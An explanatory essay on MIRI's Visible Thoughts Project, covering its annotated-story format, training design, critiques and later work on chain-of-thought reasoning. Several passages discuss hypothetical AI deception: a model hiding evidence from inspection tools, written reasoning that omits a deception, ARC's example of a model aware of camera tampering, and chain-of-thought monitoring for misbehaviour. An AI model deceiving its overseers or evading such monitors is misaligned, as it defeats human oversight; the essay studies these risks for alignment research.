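# Why MIRI wanted annotated reasoning data: the rationale of the Visible Thoughts Project

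## What MIRI proposed and what it hoped to learn

The Visible Thoughts Project was an attempt to build a collection of stories annotated with the storyteller's reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation, announced the project in November 2021 with a budget of $1.2 million and closed it in May 2024. MIRI planned to train a language model on these stories and see whether the model would write out its reasoning before its output, in words that people could read and alter.

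MIRI works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had been its executive director since 2015, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

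### Language models in late 2021

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, does this with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Short passages written by language models were already hard to tell from human writing. In OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), about 80 people in the United States tried to distinguish GPT-3's news articles from those on a news site. The articles were around 200 words long, and the readers were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They scored 86% on text from a deliberately bad model. A second test with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), which tested three kinds of text, untrained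 readers did no better and tended to judge by the surface of the prose.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that GPT-3 could lose coherence over long passages and contradict itself. Similar problems appeared in AI Dungeon, a text adventure that Nick Walton first built in 2019. The player types whatever they like, and a language model fills the role of dungeon master, the narrator who invents the world of a role-playing game and responds to the player's actions. The game ran on GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, until July 2020, when paying players got a version built on GPT-3. Reviewers of the earlier version enjoyed its inventiveness but complained about its memory.

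Nobody could say why either model had chosen a given word. The parameters determine every choice, but training doesn't label what they do. An engineer could print out every multiplication that led to the word "zombie" and still not know why the model had put a zombie in the story. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists among GPT-3's limitations that its decisions are "not easily interpretable". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that for decades most people in the field thought such models were black boxes that were impossible to open, and that the researcher Chris Olah was among the first to try systematically.

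### The hypothesis

MIRI hypothesized that training a language model to produce visible thoughts could make it more understandable. Visible thoughts are text that the model writes before its output to help produce that output. They are meant for the system's operators or programmers to read, and the player of the game never sees them. Soares added that the training might also make models more capable, though that was not the goal.

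MIRI wanted the thoughts to help produce the next piece of text, so they had to come before it. They could sum up recent events, but they couldn't merely explain what had already happened in the game. A model asked afterward why the zombies attacked will give a reason, but that reason cannot have shaped the story. Putting the thoughts first makes it possible for them to shape the story but doesn't guarantee it, since a model could write a sensible plan and then a story that doesn't depend on it. MIRI hoped for a system whose operators could watch the plan form and get a different story by changing it.

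This aim was more modest than Olah's. His line of work, which MIRI calls Circuits after a series of his papers, studies a network's internal computation directly. MIRI instead proposed training a network to produce readable intermediate work, without examining or constraining how it did so internally. Soares presented this as a different approach where progress might also be possible, not as a better one.

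### The alignment plans behind it

MIRI's first reason for wanting a game narrator to show its reasoning was that many proposals for making advanced AI safe already assumed something similar. Soares pointed to a survey by Evan Hubinger and to work by Olah and two other alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike. Some of these plans assume that people can inspect an AI's thinking well enough to catch early signs of deception. Others assume that its thoughts will resemble human ones, at least piece by piece, so that developers can train them against the thoughts of real people.

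*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) begins with a plan that depends on people being able to inspect a trained agent. The plan is to train the agent in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation. People then use transparency tools, which are methods for looking inside a network, to check the agent for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour.

The next plan in the survey, imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, is more complicated. It involves a model M and a human H. Amp(M), the "amplified" model, is the procedure in which H answers questions with M's help. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M). This gives H a better assistant, which improves Amp(M), so the developers train M to imitate the improved version and repeat the process. With unlimited data and computing power, M would end up answering like an enormous tree of people who consult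 one another. Each time the target of imitation changes, H checks M for signs of deception with help from the previous version of the model.

Both plans depend on the inspection working, and Hubinger was not confident that it would. He thought the first plan could plausibly catch a model that had learned a mistaken stand-in for the intended goal, but was unlikely to catch one that tried to fool the inspection tools. The second plan requires checks frequent enough to find deception just as it starts, because a deceptive model may begin to hide the evidence.

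Olah's version appears in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which Hubinger wrote after long discussions with him. In it, developers inspect a finished model before releasing it, and if it has learned the wrong thing, they discard it and start over. They could also give the model feedback during training on both its answers and how it reached them, much as teachers ask students to show their work. But a model trained this way may learn to look right to its inspectors without being right, a danger Olah and his co-authors had already pointed out.

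Hubinger and Olah had in mind tools that inspect the network itself. Text that a model writes is less reliable to inspect, because the model could in principle write anything. But an overseer can read text today without any new science, which is presumably why MIRI could count these plans as relying on readable thoughts "in one form or another".

Soares did not say which proposals he had in mind for the human-like kind of thought, but imitative amplification is a close match. It is supposed to be safe because people do all the thinking in that imaginary tree, and its usefulness depends on whether hard problems break down into steps that people can take. Hubinger noted that if some problems need flashes of insight that no tree of small steps can reproduce, the system will be too weak to compete with less careful ones. Training a model on human thoughts, each followed by the text it led to,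 seems to rely on the same assumptions on a smaller scale.

Soares had little hope for any of these plans, but he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence on how far modern AI systems could, in the words of MIRI's announcement, "factor their cognition through human-interpretable visible intermediates". This means splitting thinking into stages and writing down the result of each in a form people can read, so that later stages work from what earlier ones wrote. Even a complete success would leave open whether a model with something to hide would put it in its thoughts, because a dungeon master has no motive to deceive its operators. A failure might mean only that GPT-3 was too weak. Soares also warned that people who favoured such plans did not necessarily accept the experiment as a test of what they were unsure about, and he invited them to suggest a better one.

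### Zombies at the academy

The sample that Soares put in the announcement shows most clearly what MIRI wanted from its authors. A complete story in this form is called a thought-annotated run and consists of steps. In each step, the dungeon master thinks, shows the player some story text (the story prompt), receives the player's action, and restates that action as part of the story (the outcome). Short batches of thoughts can also follow the story prompt and the action, though MIRI warns in its later guide for authors that these will often be empty.

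The sample opens with thoughts about the main plot, in which Prota (the standard name for the protagonist in the thoughts) studies at a magical academy under attack by zombies. The quest will be medium-length. Since this is the beginning, the player needs some backstory and has to learn who they are, so the first story prompt may be longer than usual. It should also contain a first surprising sign of the attack.

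The story prompt comes next and is set on the player's first day of classes. They arrived late the night before and missed the tour, but their roommate Lior has promised to help them find their way around. As the two reach the dining hall for breakfast, they hear a shout in the distance.

The dungeon master now notes what follows from this text, which is that Prota doesn't know the way around, the roommate is male and named Lior, and other people in the hall will also have heard the shout. The player types a question about what that was. In a one-line thought, the dungeon master infers that Prota is talking to Lior. The outcome then turns the question into something Prota says to him, which completes a step.

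The thoughts that open the second step are the most instructive. Lior knew the way to the dining hall, so he must have arrived earlier and taken the tour, which means he will have met the other students and will recognise the voice. It belongs to Morven, an aggressive first-year fire mage who is out of sight, has just found a zombie and is about to attack it with fire. Lior knows who is shouting and what Morven can do, but he doesn't know about the zombie, so he will worry that Morven is going to set something alight. He is on good terms with Prota, so he will speak his mind. The story prompt comes after these thoughts and contains only Lior's remark that it sounded like Morven and that he hopes the academy isn't about to burn down.

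A player who reads that line learns about a hot-headed student but not about zombies, while an operator who has read the thoughts knows what is really going on, why Lior is wrong, and roughly what Prota will find by following the noise. A narrator also needs to keep track of who knows what so that the story stays consistent. The step ends when the player asks Lior whether they should go and look or whether that is too dangerous, and the outcome repeats the question as Prota's speech.

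MIRI distinguished four kinds of thought and gave each its own typographical mark.

| Kind of thought | Mark | In the academy sample |
|---|---|---|
| About the fictional world (Watsonian) | Plain text | Lior doesn't know that Morven has found a zombie |
| About the story as a story (Doylist) | Parentheses | The shout is there to introduce the opening premise |
| Facts to remember | Square brackets | Morven is a fire mage |
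| Reflection on the thinking itself (optional) | Curly braces | None |

The first two are named after Dr Watson, who narrates the Sherlock Holmes stories, and Arthur Conan Doyle, who wrote them. If asked why he and Holmes ran into a thief in an alley, Watson would say that the thief was on his way back from the pub. Doyle would say that his characters were stuck and needed a clue, and that a little action wouldn't hurt. MIRI's guide uses this example and tells authors that a good dungeon master typically thinks in both ways. Marks can also combine. The note on the quest's length is both a remark about the story and a fact to keep, so it has parentheses inside square brackets.

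Reflection was for moments when the narrator notices that the story has no obvious way forward, or that a line of thought has stalled, and has to back up and think again. The narrator rarely needs it two steps into a story.

### How much text MIRI wanted

MIRI expected an average step to contain about 250 words of thoughts, 50 words of story prompt, and an action of 2 to 20 words. That is roughly 300 words a step, with about five words of thoughts for every word the dungeon master shows the player. A run of 1,000 steps would be about 300,000 words. MIRI wanted 10 such runs at first and then about 100, for a total of about 30 million words.

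MIRI guessed that each run would take a skilled author two months. A hundred runs would then take 200 months, or nearly 17 years, which MIRI put at 20 author-years. Even 20 years looks optimistic, because an author would have to write about 5,800 words every working day to finish a 300,000-word run in the 2.4 months available. MIRI did say that the stories need not be of publishable quality, so long as the world responded coherently to the characters.

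This was a small dataset by the standards of machine learning. Thirty million words take up about 180 megabytes, while GPT-3 was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. The size suited fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. Walton had fine-tuned the second version of AI Dungeon on only about 30 megabytes, but he had scraped most of that material from a website where people post interactive stories. No such website existed for dungeon masters' thoughts, so authors would have to write nearly all of MIRI's dataset from scratch.

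The length of the individual runs immediately drew the objection that many short, varied stories would teach a model more than a few very long ones, and would be easier to commission. Language models of the time could take in about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps five steps of a run, so a model would never see more than a small part of a 1,000-step story at once. MIRI replied that long stories are easier to write, step for step, because an author can take a premise and keep developing it, whereas a plot that develops meaningfully within 100 steps needs careful planning around a player who may do anything. It offered to pay in proportion for shorter runs if people could make them work, and in its later guide it asked for runs of a few hundred to a thousand steps.

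Soares thought it plausible that GPT-3 would be unable to use the data at all, however long the runs were. In that case, he wrote, GPT-4 or another future system might be able to use it.

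## Whether written thoughts would drive the output

MIRI's hypothesis depends on the model's thoughts affecting its story. If they do, an operator who reads them sees part of the process that produced the story, rather than just a second piece of fiction.

A model can easily make up an explanation afterwards, even for text it didn't write. If someone gave it a scene from Dickens and asked why a character lied, it would supply a reason. So when a model explains its own finished story, the explanation may be a good reading of the story, but it is poor evidence of how the model wrote it.

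Whether a thought that comes first actually affects the story depends on what the model learns in training.

### Training in two parts

MIRI's initial idea was to retrain a large existing model, such as GPT-3 or Google's T5, to work in two modes, one for thoughts and one for story prompts. It guessed that only a model at least close to GPT-3's level could make real use of the thoughts. If MIRI couldn't get such a model, it might try to train a smaller one of its own.

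The thought mode takes the most recent part of the history, including earlier thoughts, and gives a probability to each possible next thought:

P(thought | history)

The vertical bar means "given". The story mode takes the same history plus the new thought, and gives a probability to each possible story prompt:

P(story prompt | history, thought)

In training, both modes would work from what human authors had written. In use, the thought mode would write a thought of its own and the story mode would continue from there, so the probability of getting a particular pair is the product of the two:

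P(thought, story prompt | history) = P(thought | history) × P(story prompt | history, thought)

MIRI proposed to train each mode by minimising log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the author wrote. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, 1/2 gives 1 bit, and 1/16 gives 4 bits. The loss depends only on how well each mode predicts the authors' words, so training never compares the thoughts with the computation inside the network.

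### The ferryman's excuse

In an invented step, Prota reaches a river at dusk and asks the ferryman for a crossing. In the thoughts, the dungeon master decides that soldiers, whom the story hasn't mentioned before, crossed an hour ago and ordered the ferryman to carry nobody else. The ferryman is afraid of them and won't admit it to a stranger, so he will blame the river. In the story prompt, he looks at the water for a long time and says it's too high tonight.

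This example treats the excuse as a single choice to keep the numbers simple. From the history alone, a good model might give a probability of 1/16 to the ferryman blaming the river, since he could also agree, name a price or ask who Prota is. With the thought in its input, it might give 1/2, which would lower the loss on this choice from 4 bits to 1. A story mode that ignored the thought would have a loss 3 bits higher, so training discourages ignoring it.

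This pressure would tie the story to the thoughts, but only as strongly as the thoughts are informative. Averaged over the dataset, the thoughts can reduce the prediction loss by at most their conditional mutual information with the story prompts, which is how much they reveal about the coming text beyond what the history already reveals. If the soldiers and their order had appeared a page earlier, the story mode could have predicted the excuse without the thought, and training would do little to make it rely on the thought.

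So the design guarantees that the story mode has the thought in its input and, with good data, encourages the mode to use it. But the story mode might respond only to the words about blaming the river, and write the same line if someone deleted the soldiers and the fear. An operator who read that the ferryman was afraid would then learn something about the character, but not why the model wrote the line. The operator also wouldn't know why the thought mode came up with soldiers, so part of what needs explaining has moved from the story to the thought. MIRI accepted this limitation.

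Some details of the story would not come from the written thoughts. MIRI's guide for authors requires the thoughts to contain the pieces needed for a clear and interesting prompt, but they needn't justify every detail. In one of the guide's examples, the dungeon master decides in the thoughts that a magical creature will appear, but the creature is first identified as a centaur in the story prompt. The rule is sensible because justifying every detail would take writers too long, but a model trained on their work would learn to make some of its choices without writing them down first.

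When Soares posted the announcement on LessWrong, a forum used by many alignment researchers, one reader asked whether this setup could reveal anything about the internal state of either model if one wrote the thoughts and another took them as input. Strictly speaking, it couldn't, because the thoughts are internal only to the combined system, in the way that a memo between two departments is internal to a company. The memo can be well worth reading, but it doesn't show what went on inside either department.

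### How MIRI would have judged success

MIRI wanted the thoughts to give "some qualitative access to the system's internals". An untrained observer should be able to accurately predict the story's local developments from the thoughts, which should also occasionally answer questions about why things in the story happened. If the operators didn't like where the story was going, they should be able to redirect it in a controllable way by changing the thoughts. MIRI set no threshold for meeting any of these goals in the announcement.

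The prediction test needs a comparison because readers who have seen only the history will often guess what comes next. A fair version would give one group of readers the history and another group the history plus the thoughts, then measure how much better the second group did. Even a large difference wouldn't prove that the thoughts had shaped the story, since the thoughts and the story could both follow from the same features of the history.

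Questions about why something happened are harder to score. In the story, the ferryman refuses because he fears the soldiers, but the soldiers may have had no part in why the model wrote a refusal. MIRI asked only for explanations within the story, and only occasionally. Thoughts about the story as a story, such as a note that Prota shouldn't cross yet, come closer to explaining the model's output, but they too are text that a model has learned to produce.

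Editing the thoughts is the most informative test because it keeps the history fixed. An operator could replace the ferryman's fear with a need for money, so that he intends to take Prota across for double the fare. The operator would then generate many continuations from each version and compare them. If the ferryman refuses just as often after the edit, the thought wasn't affecting that choice.

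A change in the output isn't enough for a pass, though, because almost any alteration to a language model's input can alter its output. Adding an irrelevant sentence might also change what the ferryman does. This is presumably why MIRI asked for "different sensible outputs" and for control. The edited story should have a ferryman who wants money, and the river should still be there. Another useful test would be to reword the original thought without changing its meaning, which should leave the story much as it was.

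An operator who could do this reliably would benefit even without understanding the network. One reader of the announcement pointed out that safeguards applied to a system's thoughts before it acts are safer than safeguards applied only to its actions. Safeguards on thoughts only work if the actions depend on the thoughts, including in cases nobody has thought to test.

### Doubts on LessWrong

Several readers doubted that the written thoughts would drive the model's output. One argued that a model could predict human thoughts and the story through unrelated mechanisms, so the predicted thoughts might reveal nothing about how it predicted the story. The same reader preferred the approach of Ought, a research organisation with more detailed proposals for splitting a problem into smaller ones so that later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. In MIRI's plan, by contrast, the model would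 predict the thoughts and nobody would check that they were relevant.

Someone replied that it might depend on whether the thought comes before or after the story text. That is true, but a model can have a thought in its input without using it. Another reply suggested that the idea was to train the model so that its thoughts "do map onto the calculations going on inside". The proposed training would encourage the story mode to use whatever is informative in a thought, through any internal computation that lowers the loss, so it doesn't aim directly at that match. Only the editing test would show whether the story mode had used the thought.

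Another reader worried that making the story depend on a thought would tie it to an unnecessary component and limit its complexity. The reply was that thoughts are meant to narrow the possibilities. A plan for a realist novel about fifteenth-century France and a plan for a surrealist space opera rule out very different things, but either book can be equally complex. This seems correct and agrees with the arithmetic above, since a thought that ruled nothing out would save no bits and the model would gain nothing from using it.

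The human authors might also rationalise, thinking of a good line first and then inventing the thoughts that supposedly led to it. One commenter suggested having one person write the thoughts and another write the next piece of story, with no other communication between them. The two people who wrote MIRI's longer sample run had already done something like this. They alternated as they wrote each action, thought and story prompt in turn, so neither ever wrote a prompt from their own thought. One of them reported that this made it immediately obvious when a thought didn't specify enough for the prompt.

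This method addresses the problem of output that depends on thoughts the author never wrote down. Suppose a lone author privately decides that the ferryman is Prota's uncle and makes his dialogue warmer as a result. A model trained on that step learns to add details that the written thoughts don't explain. A second writer who works only from the written thoughts can't pass on the secret. However, MIRI's later guide didn't require a second writer and allowed one author to play both dungeon master and player.

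Rationalised thoughts may be less of a problem for the editing test than they first appear. Some readers proposed paying people to annotate existing stories, which would have been cheaper. Such an annotator knows how the scene ends and can write a thought that gives it away completely. Training on these thoughts would strongly encourage a model to rely on them, so its thoughts could drive its story even though the annotator's thoughts hadn't driven the original. But the thoughts would less closely resemble those of a person making up a story, with false starts and rejected options, and some of the alignment plans depend on that resemblance. A writer who had tried annotating finished text also found it much harder than thinking first and writing the prompt that resulted.

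Another commenter wondered whether readers could tell genuine thoughts from invented ones. They proposed hiding the thoughts in a finished run, asking a second team to write replacements, and rewarding that team if it persuaded judges that its version was the original. If the judges couldn't tell, then a thought could be convincing without that being evidence that it was genuine, even when humans write and judge the thoughts. MIRI could have run this experiment cheaply before paying for a hundred stories.

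One commenter therefore expected people to mistake the thoughts for a description of the model's calculations. GPT-3 was bad at everyday physics but had read a lot about physics, so its thoughts might make it look as if it understood the subject. The reply was again to edit the thoughts and see what changed, but this answers only part of the concern. A thought about a rope being too weak for Prota's weight might cause the rope to snap in the story even if the model is hopeless at working out which ropes hold. The commenter also asked for studies of whether the thoughts helped users in practice, for example to predict or debug failures, and editing the thoughts is no substitute for such studies.

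### Right answers from wrong reasoning

It is hard to say what counts as a mistake in a story, so another reader suggested trying the idea first on mathematics, starting with long division. A computer can generate any number of math problems with correct explanations. The experimenters would train one model on problems and final answers, and another on problems, explanations and final answers.

The comparison would show whether explanations helped the model learn, but the mistakes would be more interesting. If the model often got the explanation wrong but the answer right, it would probably be producing the two separately, which the proposer called a bad sign for alignment through visible thoughts. The model might also make its errors where they are hardest to notice. In a chain of reasoning from A to F, the first and last steps might be right and the middle ones wrong, as sometimes happens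 when a student knows what a proof has to conclude.

A single case would prove little, since two errors can cancel and some answers are easy to guess, but a pattern over thousands of problems would be much better evidence. Conversely, if an error in the third line regularly led to exactly the wrong answer that the error implies, the answer must depend on the written work. Stories allow a limited version of this check. When the thoughts record that Lior is male and the next line calls him "she", the story mode has failed to use that fact.

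Existing evidence from mathematics was mixed. OpenAI had fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on word problems. It scored 20.6% when it wrote out a full solution before the answer, and 5.2% when OpenAI trained it to give the answer directly. But Dan Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models became less accurate when they generated their own solutions first. Many of the steps were illogical, though often related to the question. The models did better when the researchers supplied part of a correct solution.

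That last result is close to MIRI's editing test, because people gave the model better reasoning and got better answers. Together with OpenAI's figures, it suggests that written steps can make a model's later output better or worse. But the steps may not describe the whole computation, since a long solution also gives the network more rounds of calculation before it answers. A model that can already write a plausible ferryman in one go may also depend much less on written reasoning than a model that can't do a sum in one go.

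One researcher who replied to the announcement had tried a cheaper experiment on ordinary text. Their team inserted labels, such as a book's title or the website a passage came from, at random places in the training data. They could then put a label in front of a passage to steer the model, or measure the probability the model assigned to a given label. The statistical link between labels and text grew stronger in larger models, which fits MIRI's guess that its own experiment needed something like GPT-3. But the results weren't immediately striking, and the team gave priority to other work. The labels were also far simpler than the thoughts MIRI wanted, which might track what each character in a story knows.

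### Reasoning that leaves things out

By 2025 researchers could study the same question in models that routinely wrote a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before answering. They call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its output. Anthropic and others had published work arguing that chains of thought can be unfaithful, and many people concluded that reading them was useless for analysing or monitoring AI.

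METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) disputes that conclusion. METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed that readers can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But it thought researchers were setting a very demanding standard by asking whether the reasoning always contains everything relevant to the model's decision. METR asked instead whether the reasoning contains enough for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggested that the reasoning might.

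The same text can pass one standard and fail the other. For example, a model might see a stray note containing the answer to a multiple-choice question, then write reasoning that works through the problem and reaches that answer without mentioning the note. This reasoning is unfaithful under a standard that requires it to include every important influence. It may still let a reader catch the model using the leaked answer, perhaps because the working is far too thin to support such a confident choice. A reported rate of faithfulness therefore means little without the researchers' scoring rule.

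MIRI's tests are closer to METR's standard. A reader can predict that a magical creature is about to appear without knowing that it will be a centaur, and an operator can change the ferryman's mind without a full account of why he thought as he did. METR's finding therefore mildly supports the hypothesis, though only indirectly, because these models weren't imitating the thoughts of human storytellers.

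It is less encouraging for the alignment plans that led MIRI to the experiment, because written reasoning could be informative about most of what a model does and still leave out a deception. Editing the written thoughts wouldn't rule this out, since an operator can't edit a thought the model never wrote down.

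## Why MIRI wanted people to write the thoughts, and why in stories

MIRI looked for readable reasoning in stories because language models already wrote good English and a thoughtful author can say how a story came about. Examples from arithmetic or computer code would have been cheaper. MIRI offered to pay people to write down the thoughts behind their stories because hardly anyone had done so before.

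### Good prose and introspective authors

In MIRI's 2021 announcement, Soares wrote that the best things AI systems made were English paragraphs. This matters for the experiment because a failure is easier to interpret on a task the model does well. If a model wrote sensible thoughts about a bridge and then designed one that would fall down, it would be hard to tell whether the thoughts didn't guide the design or the model just couldn't design bridges.

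The premise is sound for paragraphs but weaker for whole stories, because models were strong at prose but lost track of characters and events over long passages. Much of the dungeon master's work in the academy sample consists of keeping track of these, so MIRI was asking for written reasoning about continuity as well as prose.

The argument also depends on authors being able to report their own thinking. People do many things without knowing how, such as recognising a friend's voice on the phone. Soares thought that running a text adventure was easier to put into words, at least for an unusually introspective author, who could write down how and why they would get from the player's action to the next piece of story. MIRI asked applicants who wanted its support to describe an annotated run in their own words and to write two steps they thought were good, one borderline step and one bad step.

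Some readers on LessWrong doubted that a dungeon master was the right person to ask. A dungeon master simulates a world, shapes a plot, guesses what the player wants and tries to write decent prose, all at once. One reader suggested starting with a narrator who only simulates the world, since the reasoning would then have a single clear aim. Another pointed out that narrators plan a lot in advance, think little during routine exchanges and concentrate at critical moments. If the format has a place for thoughts at every step, authors may fill it with thoughts they wouldn't otherwise have had. Recording a dungeon master thinking aloud might come closer to the real process.

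Finally, the argument assumes that a model can learn from the written thoughts. This is the easiest assumption to accept, because the thoughts are just more text. A model that can learn to predict the next paragraph of a story can presumably learn to predict the thought that came before it. Novels contain the results of an author's planning but very little of the planning itself, which MIRI's dataset would supply.

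But learning to predict an author's thoughts about dungeons may not help with anything else. A researcher from EleutherAI, which trains and publicly releases language models, objected that the request was tied to one topic and might not generalise. Soares had already accepted that the technique would have to generalise to help align artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work), but his reasons for choosing stories are not evidence that it would.

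### Circuits and latent knowledge

Olah's Circuits research was a search for explanations inside the network, so it didn't need people to write them. MIRI called its own project "less ambitious" and had said for years that Circuits-style research deserved as much money as anyone could productively spend on it.

MIRI did see one practical advantage in visible thoughts. They might make stories more coherent, in which case other developers would adopt them for their own reasons. When readers questioned the design, MIRI replied that most researchers follow immediate rewards, and it worried that inspecting networks wouldn't provide any. Circuits-style work has since changed direction. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work that could produce benefits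 within 18 months.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, took another approach. The motivating example in ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* is a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may have information about the tampering even though the picture it predicts looks fine. ARC wanted to train the model to report the information it has about events off screen.

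A model trained on questions that people can already answer could get all of them right by working out what a person would conclude from the picture. It would then keep giving the person's answer when the person was wrong. ARC wanted a training method that would avoid this even in the worst case, where the AI understands the world through concepts alien to people and more sophisticated than theirs.

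MIRI instead tried to make the worst case less likely by getting the AI to think more like a person. According to one participant in the discussion of ARC's work, MIRI was quite sceptical that anyone could solve the worst case. It therefore aimed for conditions in which such problems could be solved in practice.

This makes the task easier, but MIRI's training method rewards a model only for writing what a person would write. The model could learn to do that without its internal concepts becoming any less alien. Its written thoughts would then be another prediction of what a person would say, and ARC's problem would remain.

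### The dispute over length

A complete run was about 400,000 tokens long, nearly 200 times more than models of the time could process at once. The EleutherAI researcher, who offered to train MIRI's models for free, thought this length made the request hard to justify. The researcher preferred short, varied stories because language models tend to overfit on repeated material, memorising it instead of learning anything general.

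MIRI gave three reasons in reply. The main one was that each step is easier to write in a long story. Otherwise, it said, it would have asked for something like 5 long runs and 50 short fragments.

One reason was that AI Dungeon's players wanted stories to stay coherent for longer, and MIRI didn't want to build the limits of 2021's models into its data. It hoped that a model could learn from the bracketed facts in the project's format to write notes for use much later in the story. If a program kept these notes in the model's input, Morven could still be a fire mage long after his first scene had dropped out of that input.

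MIRI also had future AI in mind. It thought a system that could read a book was scarier than one that could read only a page, and might be the only kind to show the behaviour worth studying. It expected such systems to learn more easily from 100 large examples without becoming too narrow. If nobody could use the dataset yet, MIRI would leave it available as a challenge.

The EleutherAI researcher thought the claim about large examples was very plausibly false, and had a better answer on the ease of writing. MIRI needed many authors working in parallel, and far more people can write 60 pages than 600. If an author gives up halfway, the project loses 30 pages instead of 300. The researcher also questioned whether a million-dollar, multi-year effort could count as a pilot.

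One reader estimated that 1,000 steps would take about 12 hours to play, and found that a story held up as one of AI Dungeon's best had only 264 actions. Another called the prizes a lottery, since an author might write 600 pages and then find that MIRI didn't like them or that ten other people had finished first. A creative writing teacher was tempted but had a full-time job and saw little hope of finishing before ten people who didn't have one. A million dollars for the 100 runs works out to about 3.3 cents a word, and one reader said that most publications paid between 6 and 10 cents.

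The first work to meet MIRI's standard, in January 2022, was a partial run of 266 steps. It earned $5,320, since MIRI was by then offering $20 a step for partial runs. The writers were still extending it, but its length suggests that the critics had a better sense than MIRI of what writers would produce.

MIRI was right that models would be able to handle texts as long as the project's runs, and this happened sooner than its critics expected. In February 2024, three months before MIRI closed the project, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in up to a million tokens, more than enough for two complete runs.

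### Cheaper places to find thoughts

Several readers thought MIRI could find suitable thoughts without commissioning whole stories. They suggested paying fan fiction writers to annotate their existing stories, or using a published collection of annotated *Star Wars* screenplays. Others proposed videos of people talking while they play a game, and chess games in which a player explains the moves. The proposal to start with mathematics would have cost even less.

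Most of these sources lack something MIRI wanted. A player who explains a chess game afterwards already knows who won. Notes on a screenplay may describe how a scene changed between drafts, but they won't cover every decision on the page. Someone talking through a game as they play describes their thoughts as they occur, but those thoughts are about playing the game, not inventing it.

Computer code was the hardest suggestion to dismiss. Programmers write comments in their code to explain what it is for, and language models had already been trained on a great deal of commented code. One reader asked what MIRI hoped to learn from annotated dungeons that it couldn't learn from those models. A comment often comes just before the code it describes, so researchers could run MIRI's editing test at almost no cost by changing the comment and seeing whether the model wrote different code. This would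 have been a good first experiment, although comments usually leave out the options a programmer rejected and are addressed to other programmers, so they cover much less of the thinking than MIRI wanted.

Even a small set of stories might have shown MIRI early on whether the method was promising. A researcher who had trained models on labelled text said that the benefit of fine-tuning typically grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. By that rule, doubling the data from one million words to two million helps about as much as doubling it from 15 million to 30 million.

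A polished result might have needed more text than MIRI planned to buy. Someone had fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Tumblr posts, using about four times as much text as MIRI wanted. The model learned the general pattern quickly, but it was still improving when training ended and still sometimes made mistakes about how the conversations worked. Thirty million words might therefore have produced a model that usually wrote plausible thoughts but sometimes failed at random.

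### Readable reasoning arrived without the stories

While MIRI was looking for authors, other researchers found cheaper ways to get models to write out their reasoning. Maxwell Nye and colleagues published *Show Your Work* (2021) within days of MIRI's announcement. They trained a model to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before giving a result. When evaluating polynomials, a fine-tuned model was right 51% of the time with a scratchpad and 32% without one. A program could produce the worked steps, so people didn't have to write down their own thoughts.

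Jason Wei and colleagues at Google needed even less for *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), because they did no extra training. They wrote worked solutions to eight word problems, put them before a new problem and let the model continue. Their largest model, with 540 billion parameters, went from solving 18% of a set of school mathematics problems to solving 57%. Small models didn't benefit, which fits MIRI's guess about how large a model it needed.

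People did write the reasoning examples, but eight were enough. The model's original training data presumably included many textbooks and worked solutions, so the examples only had to show it which kind of text to produce. This undermines the premise that MIRI needed a new corpus, at least for reasoning that people already publish, such as worked arithmetic. Very few dungeon masters publish notes on the reasoning behind their stories.

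Reinforcement learning then reduced the human part further. A model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers used this method to build reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of one of these, o1, in September 2024.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a fuller account of its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To make a version called R1-Zero, its researchers told a pretrained model to write its reasoning before its answer and rewarded it mainly for correct answers, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

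R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes switched between languages. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek began by fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples, some of which were R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had cleaned up. DeepSeek also added a reward for staying in one language, and found that this slightly reduced performance.

People therefore did little to teach the model to reason, but they helped more in keeping its reasoning readable. This somewhat supports MIRI's case, since MIRI wanted readable reasoning. Three years after the announcement, a reader commented on it again, crediting Soares with a good prediction about gains in ability but doubting that thought-annotated text had contributed to the new models.

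MIRI's dataset might still have been useful for stories, because a plot has no correct answer that a program could check, as a mathematics problem does.

### Whether the reasoning stays readable

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. By 2025, researchers valued it enough to worry about losing it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a reasoning model's chain of thought can be a far more effective way to detect misbehaviour than watching only its actions and final outputs. But OpenAI shared a wider concern that changes in training methods, data or scale could remove this advantage.

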